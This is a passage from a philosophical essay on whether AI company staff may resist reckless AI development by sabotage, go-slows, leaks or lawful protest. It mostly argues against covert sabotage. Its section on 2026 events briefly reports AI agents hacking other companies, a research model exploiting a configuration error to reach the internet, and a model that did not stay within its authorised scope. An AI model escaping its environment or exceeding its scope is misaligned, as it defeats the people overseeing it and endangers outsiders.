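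Edyvane and Kulenovic also say that covert acts are still subject to public judgement. Swartz had published his reasons more than two years before his arrest, so anyone could argue with them. But a saboteur whom nobody discovers never has to answer such objections.

### Secret resistance to slavery

Even Rawls allows some covert resistance. Edyvane and Kulenovic cite his example of people who secretly broke the fugitive slave laws, under which Americans could go to prison for helping others escape from slavery. They take him to mean that people may resist in secret when the consequences of resisting openly would be too terrible. An employee who expects an AI catastrophe might reason that if helping people escape from slavery justified secrecy, preventing millions of deaths must justify it too.

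But the slavery case is clear for reasons besides the size of the wrong. A family that hid a fugitive knew, without needing an expert, what would happen if the slave catchers found him. Hiding him and keeping quiet about it both protected him directly. An employee who sabotages a model usually has only a forecast of the harm and can't tell whether a delay will save anyone. Her secrecy keeps the sabotage from being found and repaired, and keeps her from being caught.

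An imminent catastrophe would be more like the slavery case, but even an emergency can justify acting without permission much more easily than it can justify a cover-up. Suppose the evaluator learns one night that a customer is using a model to build a weapon, and only she can shut the model off before morning. Few people would tell her to wait for permission, but she has no reason to hide what she has done. She can shut the model off and then call her manager and the police, and if she was mistaken, the company can turn it back on.

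An employee who commits sabotage to prevent deaths would have a reason to hide it if her managers were certain to reverse her decision and no authority would step in. The case for covert sabotage is strongest here, provided that the evidence is good, the damage hurts nobody and the delay would prevent the deaths. But she would struggle to know that all of this was true, especially if she couldn't discuss it with anyone.

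### The secret go-slow

An employee who quietly works below her ability destroys nothing and can stop whenever she likes. A defender of this tactic could cite Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist reluctant to take a weapons job, and argue that George could accept the job and work slowly, which would keep a more eager chemist from taking it.

Small acts of this kind can add up. Edyvane and Kulenovic cite the anthropologist James Scott, who argues that foot-dragging by many thousands of peasants can ruin their rulers' plans. But Scott's peasants feared retaliation if they objected openly, and they far outnumbered the researchers at an AI company, so each researcher would have to slow down a lot. If enough researchers were willing to do that, they could announce a strike instead, and managers would know what to change to end it.

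George would also have to deceive his colleagues every day, perhaps for years, while they planned their work around his. By pretending to share a purpose he rejects, he would give up much of the integrity that Williams wanted to defend.

### What secrecy costs when the cause is right

A saboteur who is right that her company is reckless could still be wrong about this particular model, or about what her interference will do to it. Because she is acting in secret, she can't ask a colleague whether the damage might make the model less safe, and she may never hear that her managers had already fixed the fault that worried her. The more insiders make such judgements alone, the more likely it is that one of them will make a bad mistake.

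Some of the colleagues a saboteur deceives may share her fears. They could spend weeks looking for the cause of a failure she caused, and managers could blame one of them for it. She may then have to choose between confessing and watching that colleague lose their job, whereas someone who commits civil disobedience takes the punishment herself.

Sabotage can also corrupt safety work, even when the saboteur means to damage only the product. If someone has secretly interfered with a model, safety staff may mistake the effects for a dangerous tendency in the model, or overlook a real one. The company could also come to distrust the tests meant to detect such tendencies.

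Other dissenters would suffer if the company discovered a secret act of disobedience. It would have reason to suspect everyone who had voiced similar worries, and might give safety staff and outside auditors less access to its models. OpenAI has dismissed three safety staff for what it called a breach of trust, an accusation they dispute. After a proven case of sabotage, people would more readily believe such an accusation, even if it were false.

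Delmas considers a related argument, that a movement should behave now as it wants everyone to behave later. She replies that some suffragettes burned golf courses with acid, and this didn't show that they were unfit to live with men as equals. That seems right about the suffragettes, because damaging golf courses didn't conflict with their demand for the vote. But many dissenting AI staff demand that companies be honest about their systems and let outsiders check them, and someone who sabotages a system in secret is neither honest about their own actions nor willing to have them checked.

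### Whether radicals help moderates

Supporters of more radical tactics answer the worry about other dissenters by arguing that radicals can make moderates look reasonable. Managers who would have ignored a petition may then negotiate with the petitioners to avoid something worse. Social scientists call a movement's radicals its radical flank, and Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that technology workers need one.

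Abdalla searched US newspapers for protests and other political acts by staff at Google and Microsoft, and found 153 up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks to the media and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits made up 16%. He considers this activism moderate by the standards of earlier labour movements. He also thinks it has become less effective, partly because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel when staff object.

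Abdalla then asked current and former employees of the two companies, all of whom had taken part in such activism, to compare 37 kinds of action. They saw four at a time and picked the ones with the most and least impact, then did the same for risk. The group of actions that Abdalla labels "violence", which includes sabotage, ranked highest for both impact and risk. The group that includes deliberately minimal work ranked lowest for impact and near the lowest for risk.

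These ratings are weak evidence about what works. Only five people completed a full set. When Abdalla split the answers in half and ranked the actions from each half, the rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92, but that doesn't show the ratings are accurate. He says he was measuring activists' perceptions. His count of actions also depends on what newspapers chose to report about two companies.

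Research on radical flanks is mixed. Abdalla cites Haines, as well as Simpson and colleagues, who found that radicals increase support for moderates. He also cites Tompkins, who found that violent flanks brought more repression but did not necessarily hold a movement back. Abdalla warns that radicals who go too far can discredit everyone, and that many of these studies concern democracies, which are very different from workplaces.

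Delmas also discusses Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's study of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns, in which large nonviolent campaigns were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Delmas points out that this is evidence against violence rather than secrecy. The study therefore doesn't show whether peaceful covert acts work or backfire.

The argument that a radical flank makes moderates look more reasonable applies poorly to covert sabotage. Managers can't compare petitioners with a saboteur they have never heard of. If they find evidence of sabotage, the petitioners may look more reasonable, but they also become suspects, because they work in the same offices and have the same complaints. Martin Luther King Jr. could warn white Americans that Black Americans would turn to Malcolm X if peaceful protest failed, and the public could tell the two men apart, but a company that hasn't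 identified its saboteur can't tell which of its critics are moderates.

Abdalla notes that a radical flank need not be violent, and it can also act openly. Some employees could strike for a halt to frontier training while others petition for honest safety reports. Managers would then know what each group wanted and whom they could negotiate with.

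## The case for staying within the law

Another advantage of open strikes and petitions over sabotage is that they are usually legal. Some philosophers think dissenters in a liberal democracy should nearly always stick to legal means. On this view, the evaluator may argue her case, organise, sign letters, report to the Attorney General, refuse a task or resign, but she shouldn't occupy the lobby, leak files illegally or damage the company's work.

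Someone can hold this view without trusting AI companies at all. It rests on the claims that the evaluator is free to persuade other people and that she might be wrong.

### Raz on the right to civil disobedience

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known arguments for this view in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he starts from the idea that a right protects people even when they use it badly. The right to vote, for example, includes the right to vote for a terrible candidate. A right to civil disobedience would therefore protect people whose causes we oppose. If the evaluator had a right to occupy the lobby until the company withdrew a model, colleagues who wanted a model released would have the same right.

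Raz thinks people have a right to civil disobedience only in an illiberal state. A government that bans peaceful opposition denies its citizens part of their moral right to take part in politics, and they may exercise that part as if the law recognised it. A liberal state already protects all of that right by law, so its citizens can't appeal to the right to defend breaking the law.

He still accepts that particular illegal acts can be justified in a liberal state. The difference between a justified act and a right to civil disobedience matters most when the protester is mistaken. Suppose the evaluator holds a sit-in over her missing result, and the test turns out to have been faulty. A right to civil disobedience would cover her mistake, just as the right to petition covers people who sign a misguided petition. Without that right, she has to defend the sit-in on its merits, and the faulty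 test makes her case much weaker.

Critics reply that no real country is perfectly liberal. Bertrand Russell complained that the people who control the media give unpopular views little chance of a hearing unless their supporters do something sensational. Leading AI researchers hardly have this problem, since their resignations make headlines around the world. Confidentiality agreements are a better example of how a country can fall short. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, according to The Hill. If courts enforce a contract that hides a grave danger from voters, the state isn't fully protecting an insider's right to take part in politics. On Raz's reasoning, she might then have a right to describe the danger despite the contract, but not a right to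 occupy a building.

David Lefkowitz objects to Raz's argument itself. Democracies have to cut debates short to decide anything, and a minority that lost might have won with more time or money. Lefkowitz thinks the right to political participation should reduce the effect of this kind of luck, and so should include a right to keep contesting a decision after the vote, if necessary through restrained civil disobedience. His point about time seems especially relevant to AI, because companies can release several models while a legislature debates one bill. But he thinks civil disobedients may only try to persuade, so his argument doesn't support sabotage, or protests meant to make the company give in by costing it money.

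Brownlee bases the right to civil disobedience on sincere conviction, which avoids the dispute about political participation. A citizen can sincerely believe she must object to something however well her democracy works, so on Brownlee's view she still has the right in a liberal state.

### Whether disobedience is arrogant

Other critics of civil disobedience appeal to fairness between citizens. People in a democracy obey laws they voted against, and expect others to do the same. Someone who breaks a law because she disagrees with the majority takes a liberty that her fellow citizens have given up. Critics have called this a kind of blackmail. They have also called it arrogant, because the lawbreaker seems to rank her judgement above everyone else's.

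Tine Hindkjær Madsen responded to the charge of arrogance in a 2021 article, *Are Dissenters Epistemically Arrogant?* One possible reply is that thinking the majority is wrong isn't arrogant, since voters on the losing side of an election think so too. Although a vote decides what the law will be, it can't decide whether a model helps people make weapons, and the evaluator has seen a test result that the voters haven't.

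If she is arrogant, then, it must be because of how she acts on her belief. The public can still say no if she sits in the lobby and asks it to reconsider, but not if she secretly corrupts the model. The charge of arrogance is therefore much more convincing against covert sabotage than against open protest.

An employee may know better than anyone what a model can do, but that doesn't settle how much risk other people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Voters have as much standing to answer that question as she does, which is a good reason for her to make sure they hear what she found rather than decide for them.

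### The unilateralist's curse

Even modest, well-informed people can cause trouble if each of them can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people could each do something that affects everyone, and each will do it if she thinks it is for the best. The person with the most favourable view of the act will go first, and she is also the most likely to have overrated it. The act will therefore happen more often than it should.

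Suppose ten insiders could each leak a set of technical files, and the leak would do more harm than good. If each insider independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the leak to be right, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. There is therefore about a 65% chance that at least one of them leaks the files. With 50 insiders, that chance is over 99%.

If at least five of the ten had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of the mistaken leak would fall to about 1 in 600.

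That figure is too optimistic for a real company, because colleagues read the same memos and share the same fears. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a bad leak would be 10%, whether one of them could act alone or all ten had to agree. The evaluator would therefore learn more from one colleague who usually disagrees with her about AI than from five who share her outlook.

Waiting for agreement can also prevent a good act. Suppose drastic action is right, and each of the ten has a 40% chance of realising it. If any of them can act alone, somebody almost certainly will. If at least five have to agree, the chance that anyone acts drops to about 37%. Bostrom and his co-authors think people in this position should be less ready to act than their own judgement suggests, and should talk to the others or defer to what the group would decide. They don't conclude that people should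 never act alone.

The unilateralist's curse matters most for acts that one person can carry out alone and in secret and that can't be undone, such as leaks of technical files and covert sabotage. Secrecy makes the problem worse because the person deciding can't find out whether colleagues considered the same act and rejected it.

Open letters and collective refusals are affected least, since they achieve little unless many people agree. They also show staff what their colleagues think. The Google and OpenAI staff who signed the February 2026 letter about Pentagon demands said it was meant to "create shared understanding", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A report to a regulator is fairly safe too, because the regulator can check the claim before acting on it.

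### What lawful dissent achieved in 2026

The largest lawful protest of the year began on 28 July, when 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of that research. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

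Two years earlier, only 13 people had signed the letter about confidentiality agreements. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories now included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other co-founders. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously on the first day, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on GitHub.

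Executives supported the statement, which makes it harder to count as a victory for staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape its wording, and Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in early June (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The signatories also asked for the means to slow down later, without asking anyone to slow down now. In its endorsement, OpenAI likewise said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Because the request suited both staff and management, it doesn't show what happens when they disagree.

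The statement probably helped people at rival companies see that they shared a worry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly for this reason. People campaigning across the industry can also ask every company to slow down at once. A saboteur inside one company can't bring about that kind of joint slowdown.

OpenAI stopped training models in 2026, mainly because of security incidents. Axios reports that Altman said the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, forced it to pause. OpenAI had disclosed the breach a week before the statement appeared. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company set teams of agents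 to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Neither article mentions pressure from staff.

Employees may have had more influence on the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For tests to stop a launch, staff have to report the results honestly and managers have to take them seriously. This is the ordinary, lawful kind of influence that the evaluator was denied. But the summer's incidents had given managers a strong reason to listen, and nothing in the report suggests that a protest changed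 their minds. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Staff pressure is a more plausible cause of the proposals that followed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the July statement and by late November had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. OpenAI also suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei set out in early December what he wanted from legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. The signatories had requested tools of this sort. But the incidents also pushed companies in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much of this the staff achieved.

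### The objection that lawful dissent changes only words

The main objection to lawful dissent is that companies can agree with their critics and carry on as before. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time (Zvi, *AI #195*).

Days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe to release. She had spoken to more than two dozen people. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and employees said they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training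 a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that two Democratic members of Congress called for quick action, but it mentions no new law.

Research on earlier disputes partly supports the objection. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which workers, campaigners and others challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. Organisations often responded by making a small concession and delaying the rest. The researchers found that the "Pause Letter", a 2023 call for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, had minimal effect. They think such campaigns struggle when the harm hasn't happened yet and the demand threatens an organisation's central interests. Both are true of most demands to slow down AI. However, the researchers chose well-publicised cases,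 so their study can't show how often lawful dissent succeeds.

The campaign by Google's staff against Project Nimbus gives little support to breaking the law. Staff tried petitions and sit-ins, but Google kept the contract, which Pi and colleagues say prevents the company from withdrawing its services. A failed petition is a reason to break the law only if breaking it is likely to work better.

Lawful dissent has a better record when people withhold something that an organisation needs. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's links to an arms company. The university soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. That November, 20,000 Google workers walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end a rule that forced full-time staff to settle disputes privately rather than in court. Belfield (2020) describes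 both cases in *Activism by the AI Community* and credits such successes to a shared culture and the scarcity of AI talent. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have scarce skills too, but their statement contained no threat to stop work.

An employee who has lost faith in letters can try to organise a collective refusal instead of turning to sabotage. A collective refusal is also much less exposed to the unilateralist's curse. But it takes a lot of effort, and she may have to repeat it for every new project. Two Google employees who opposed a censored search engine for China in 2018 called this "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

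She can also choose a demand that the company could easily meet. Pi and colleagues suggest that when a harm has not yet happened, campaigners may do better to begin with evidence and fair procedures than to demand that an organisation withdraw its system. The evaluator's request that her company publish one missing result fits this advice.

Lawful methods can still be too slow. In Idaho, people challenged a formula that had cut their budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They won a 2017 settlement requiring the state to replace the formula, but the state hadn't fully done so by 2026. An employee who expects a catastrophe next year can't wait that long. Raz would allow that breaking the law might then be justified, but the employee would have to be right about the danger and about whether her act would reduce it.

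## Whether duties to obey a state carry over to a company

Philosophers who disagree about when people may break the law usually have a democratic state in mind. Rawls, for example, writes only about disobedience to "legitimately established democratic authority". When a manager tells the evaluator to forget about her missing test result, neither the manager nor the instruction has the backing of voters, so she may owe the company less obedience than she owes the state. But she has signed a contract with the company, which she never did with the state.

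### Walzer on the sit-down strikes

Between 1936 and 1939, American workers occupied their workplaces for a day or longer 583 times. A 1935 law had given them the right to form unions and bargain collectively, but many employers refused to comply. The strikers stopped companies from replacing them by sitting down inside the plants.

The political theorist Michael Walzer discusses the strikes against General Motors in his 1969 essay "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority". He thinks liberal theories of disobedience overlook the fact that many citizens of democracies spend the working day under an undemocratic authority. Managers at General Motors made the rules and punished people who broke them, and the workers could not vote the managers out. Walzer compares the strikers to people who protest illegally under an authoritarian regime. They were rebelling against a private government that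 the state sometimes protects, not against the democratic state itself.

Owning the machines in its plant did not obviously give General Motors a right to govern the people who operated them. As Walzer puts it, in a line quoted in Geoghegan's 1970 review *Books Walzer's Obligations*, "the issue is not ownership but what ownership entails". Workers also do not consent to the company's authority by being citizens, since voting for Congress gives them no say in the plant.

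Walzer doesn't think that workers may do whatever they like to an undemocratic employer. He counts the sit-downs as civil because the strikers met five conditions:

- They made a persuasive case that conditions at work were repressive.
- They proposed a more democratic way of making decisions there.
- They had run out of formal ways to seek redress.
- They kept coercion to a minimum and used violence mostly in self-defence.
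- They repeatedly offered to negotiate.

The evaluator could meet some of these conditions, since she has used the internal channel and would settle for an independent review of her test. She would find it harder to show repression, because she is well paid and other companies would hire her. Geoghegan notes that Walzer was wary of student militants, who had far more freedom than workers did. Leading AI researchers seem closer to the students.

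Even so, companies control what their senior researchers may say. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. No outside body had to approve this decision. Google said the paper was not good enough to publish. Ryan and colleagues recount that Gebru called this a pretext for stifling criticism.

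A more important limit of Walzer's argument is that the strikers wanted a say in decisions that governed them, whereas the evaluator is worried about people outside the company. His essay gives more direct support to the Google DeepMind staff who want a union than to a sit-in over a test result. Staff who gained a vote on company decisions could use it to launch a dangerous model, especially if they owned shares. The political theorist Peter Levine proposes judging companies, unions and governments by how they are organised inside and how they affect outsiders. An AI company run by its staff might be much better organised inside without being any better for outsiders.

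### How much a company resembles a government

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that authoritarian rule at work deserves at least as much scrutiny as the democratic state. She compares companies under unregulated capitalism to small dictatorships that watch people closely, restrict their liberties and can exile anyone who disobeys.

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have authority over their employees. They wrote that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna rather than bread. Either side can end the arrangement, so an employee who resigns has in effect fired her boss. That is close to true for a researcher whom several companies want to hire, but not for a colleague who would lose his visa along with his job. *Legitimate Authority and the Business Corporation* (Beckman, 2026)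 also disputes the premise that companies necessarily govern by authority.

This view is less helpful to employers than it looks. If a manager has no more authority over the evaluator than a customer has over a grocer, he can't appeal to a general duty to obey him, only to what she agreed to do.

In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy defends the comparison between companies and states against four objections. The first is that states may use physical force, while employers may only impose penalties such as dismissal. The second is that people are born into a state but choose an employer, and can leave a job more easily than a country. The third is that laws reach into most parts of life, while a manager's orders cover a narrow area. The fourth is that a company's powers come from the state and remain subject to it. González-Ricoy thinks the comparison holds despite these objections, and that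 employers should accept limits like those on legitimate states, including respect for civil liberties and accountability to staff.

But a theory of how society should regulate companies doesn't settle which rules an employee may break in the meantime. Because the company is subject to the state, she can take her complaint to an authority above her employer, whereas a citizen wronged by her own government may have no higher authority to turn to. The employee therefore has less reason to break public laws, even if she owes her manager very little obedience.

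### What the evaluator promised

Levine observes that very few citizens literally consent to be governed, which is why libertarians are more comfortable with companies than with governments. The evaluator consented by signing a contract and taking the salary, and her colleagues showed her unfinished work because she had agreed to keep it confidential. On this argument, her consent makes her duty to the company in one way stronger than her duty to the state.

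The argument is weaker if the employee had little choice about signing. Companies draft the confidentiality terms, and a new employee may have to accept them or lose the job. Some companies have also demanded further promises from departing employees who stood to lose their equity if they refused. But the researchers with the most leverage can't easily use this excuse, because someone who negotiated a pay package worth millions could also have asked about the confidentiality clause.

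Even a freely made promise to keep a secret may not be binding. Delmas's gangster, for example, is not bound by his promise to keep quiet about a murder. The evaluator's contract is far more reasonable, since a company has good reasons to keep its methods from rivals, but the people the model could harm never agreed to it. If she would owe them a warning without the contract, she and her employer can't remove that duty by an agreement between themselves.

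In his essays in *Obligations* (1970), Walzer holds that people have obligations only because they have agreed to them. He argues that a member of a union or a church may even have a duty to break the law, if she has committed herself to a group whose claims on her are stronger than the state's. In a review of the book, Horowitz (1970) complains that Walzer never explains whether people can withdraw their consent. He also thinks a moral theory whose highest value is keeping promises is shallow.

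Both complaints count against an employer who relies only on a signature. The evaluator can withdraw her consent to future work by resigning, but a confidentiality agreement usually continues after the job ends. If the agreement binds her because she consented to it, the company needs to explain why she can never withdraw that consent, even after learning something she could not have expected when she signed.

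### Whether she owes the company loyalty

The philosopher Ronald Duska denies that an employee such as the evaluator owes her employer loyalty in addition to whatever she promised. He thinks loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and that employment isn't one of them. According to a textbook summary by Oxford University Press, Duska concludes that a whistleblower has no duty to the company to weigh against her duty to the public. She only has to weigh her duty to the public against what she owes herself, since the company may retaliate.

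*Loyalty in business?* (Corvino, 2002) challenges Duska's argument. Duska's claim about employment is doubtful for at least some AI staff. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because she believed in a developer's mission has made a sacrifice for it, and she may feel a loyalty that a contract can't explain.

A duty of loyalty wouldn't necessarily require the evaluator to keep quiet. Robert Larmer, a Canadian philosopher, argues that whistleblowing is compatible with loyalty to an employer. The evaluator might reasonably think that the company will suffer far more from misuse of its model than from correcting a report now. Łaguna (2021), in *Employee Loyalty in Relation to the Whistleblower Directive*, concludes more narrowly that under Polish law an employee's duty of loyalty covers only what the employer does lawfully. That would help the evaluator only if leaving out her result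 was illegal.

Ewin holds in *Corporate Loyalty* that disloyalty is always a vice, although loyalty is not always a virtue. He values loyalty because it can help people trust each other. This seems right about colleagues, who rely on one another every day. It is less clear what loyalty to a listed company involves, since its owners and leaders may change completely. Someone who joined because she trusted the founders could end up working for investors she has never met.

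The evaluator's promise and any loyalty she owes give her reasons to go to her managers first, describe them fairly and disclose no more than a warning requires. She can reveal that the report omits a result without revealing how the company trains its models.

### One leak, two rules

If the evaluator leaks technical files, she breaks her promise to the company. She probably also breaks the law on trade secrets and, depending on how she got the files, the law on computer access. Even if only the company complains, these are public laws that also protect hospitals, small businesses and the company's rivals.

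She can tell the company that her promise never covered hiding a danger, but she must also explain to her fellow citizens why she may set aside a rule that they rely on and that she could have campaigned to change. Evidence that the company pressured her into signing the contract would weaken the promise, but a trade secrets law applies whether or not she signed.

In an essay on AI whistleblowers, Charles Foster, a member of the Oxford law faculty, discusses biblical instructions to obey the governing authorities. His instinct is that these forbid Christians from committing crimes but not from breaching an employment contract. He admits that this isn't self-evident, partly because Parliament makes much of employment law and partly because a chief executive may have more practical power than a government.

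Someone may be able to justify her conduct to her employer but not to the public, as a 1939 American case shows. The Supreme Court accepted that Fansteel, a metals company, had broken labour law in fighting a union. But it let the company refuse to take back workers who had occupied the plant, because it regarded the occupation as an illegal seizure of property that Fansteel's own lawbreaking did not excuse.

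The law often lets a company decide when a public rule applies, which can blur the line between public and private rules. People sitting in a lobby become trespassers if they stay after the company tells them to leave, and a memo about a launch is confidential because managers want it to be. Lawyers for the civil rights movement raised a similar point in the early 1960s, after Black students sat down at lunch counters that refused to serve them. They argued that if the police and courts enforced an owner's wish to exclude Black customers, the state was taking part in the discrimination. The Supreme Court never adopted that argument as a general rule, but in 1964 Congress banned such discrimination by businesses serving the public.

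The evaluator has a weaker moral duty to obey a law when its only effect in her case is to help managers hide a danger. A ban on leaking a memo that shows they knew about her result may have only that effect. But keeping test materials secret also protects the public if they could help someone make a weapon. She may therefore be able to justify leaking the memo to her fellow citizens but not the test materials, although her contract forbids both.

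### Whom the protest is for

Rawls's protester addresses the majority because the majority can change the law. A workplace protester could address several audiences. Managers could publish the missing result today. The board could overrule them, but may not know that the result exists. Legislators could require every developer to publish such results. The public can't instruct the company, but can stop buying its products and put pressure on legislators.

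The evaluator's dealings with managers are mostly bargaining. She and her colleagues can withhold work the company needs, and Walzer would expect them to leave room for a settlement, because he rejects unconditional surrender as a political demand. Evidence is more useful to a board than a sit-in, and she should normally be able to send the board a report without breaking any law.

When the evaluator addresses legislators or the public, her appeal is much closer to the kind Rawls had in mind. Trespassing to make that appeal is easier to defend than trespassing to get only her managers' attention, which would mean breaking a public law to win an argument inside the company. The historian Sidney Fine found that much of the public tolerated the sit-down strikers because the strikers wanted something the law had promised and their employers had denied them. The evaluator could make a similar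 case by pointing to California's reporting requirements.

### Government contracts and public missions

The comparison with a state is closer when a frontier developer works for one. If an engineer disrupts Google's classified work for the Pentagon, she obstructs a policy of an elected government. Her managers can then raise the democratic objection to lawbreaking, which would not apply to an ordinary product launch. If she leaks classified files, Delmas's objection that citizens have decided together who may keep public secrets also applies.

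But the government's mandate covers only what the government has decided, so it would not excuse a developer that hid a bad test result from the Pentagon. Voters who know nothing about a classified project also can't easily hold officials to account for it. A contract with a foreign government, such as Project Nimbus, carries no authority from American voters, even if American law permits it.

Some developers claim to serve the public, though no election or contract gave them that role. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. An employee who joined because of a statement like that can argue that she agreed to serve the mission and is doing so when she warns people about a danger. Such a company also has a harder time calling the missing result a private business matter.

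A company can't acquire a democratic mandate by announcing good intentions, so its charter doesn't give one to its managers or to an employee who objects to releasing a model. Her managers may sincerely believe that the release serves humanity, and the charter is too vague to prove them wrong. A specific promise to publish safety test results would help her more.

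## Whether reckless AI development is a wrong that justifies disobedience

Even if the evaluator owes her company little obedience, she needs a strong complaint against it to justify breaking a public law, such as trespass law. Staff who fear AI often say that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives. Philosophers disagree about whether people may break the law to protest a gamble, and much of their disagreement goes back to an argument about nuclear missiles.

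### Dworkin on nuclear protest

In 1983 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a paper in Bonn about people who broke the law to oppose new American missiles in Western Europe. He compared them with civil rights protesters, who disobeyed because segregation violated people's rights. Most opponents of the missiles, he thought, objected instead that the policy was unwise, and dangerous for the majority as well as for themselves. He concluded that it is very hard to justify disobedience over that kind of question.

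He reasons that a majority has no authority to vote away a minority's rights, so someone who defends those rights doesn't take a decision away from it. But somebody has to decide which of two defence policies is safer, and in a democracy that is the majority's job. In *Democratic Disobedience*, Markovits (2005) likewise writes that deploying the missiles may have been reckless but probably fell within a democratic government's authority.

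Dworkin also wanted a test that people could apply without first agreeing about the missiles. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply in the journal Radical Philosophy, supports that aim but rejects his conclusion. Such a test would also be useful for AI, since people disagree so much about the danger.

Employees who want to halt frontier training are in much the same position as the missile protesters. In both disputes, each side says it wants to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about how. AI companies argue that if they stopped, less responsible rivals would develop the most advanced AI first, much as governments argued that the missiles would deter a more dangerous enemy.

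But Dworkin's argument protects decisions made by a majority, such as the elected governments' decision to deploy the missiles, and executives don't represent a majority when they decide to train AI models. Executives can reply that legislators know about frontier AI and have mostly let it continue. California, for example, requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but doesn't limit how much risk they may take. This tolerance gives the companies some democratic legitimacy, though less than a government has when it carries out its own policy.

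### Whether danger is a matter of justice

The political theorist Robert Goodin answered Dworkin in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the distinction between justice and policy flimsy and arbitrary, and thought protesters should pursue the common good by challenging international and climate policies.

Nuclear power shows why the distinction is hard to draw. *A Tolerated Margin of Mess?*, an essay on civil disobedience, explains that on Dworkin's view, investing in nuclear power is a matter of policy. But building a reactor also involves deciding who will live beside it. If officials always chose sites near people too poor to object, those people could reasonably call the energy policy unjust.

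The same essay quotes Peter Singer's complaint about Rawls. Rawls thinks cruelty to animals is wrong but doesn't think we owe animals justice, so on his view no amount of cruelty to them could justify civil disobedience. A strict distinction between justice and policy has a similarly implausible result for catastrophes. Illegal protest could be justified against a policy that might kill a minority, but not against one that might kill everybody, because the second policy treats people equally. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also objects that Rawls's account is too narrow, because values such as transparency and security can support disobedience as well.

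Other theorists focus on whether public debate is working, rather than on the kind of harm at stake. Markovits thinks disobedience can serve democracy by correcting failures in its decision-making, even when nobody's rights are at issue. According to the essay, William Smith would allow disobedience when a debate leaves people out, when powerful participants manipulate it, or when it is poorly informed. The essay argues that climate protest meets all three conditions because future generations have no vote, energy companies have tried to mislead the public, and the scientific evidence supports the activists.

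AI staff can make part of this case. Foreigners and people not yet born have no say in what a Californian company does, and the evaluator's company has kept a result from the public. But the science doesn't support AI protesters as firmly as it supports climate protesters. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, Brownlee (2023) notes that academics writing in The Lancet and Nature have entertained the idea that doctors and scientists are obliged to commit civil disobedience over the climate. An AI researcher may be just as expert, but she can't point to a similar scientific consensus about extinction.

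Goodin seems right that a dangerous policy can also be unjust. Dworkin's worry still applies to an employee whose only complaint is that her company has chosen the less safe of two strategies. To answer him, she has to show that the company is wronging the people it puts at risk.

### Risking other people's lives

Suppose a man points a revolver with a thousand chambers and one bullet at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. Nothing happens, and the neighbour never finds out. The man has still wronged him, because he risked the neighbour's life in a game of his own.

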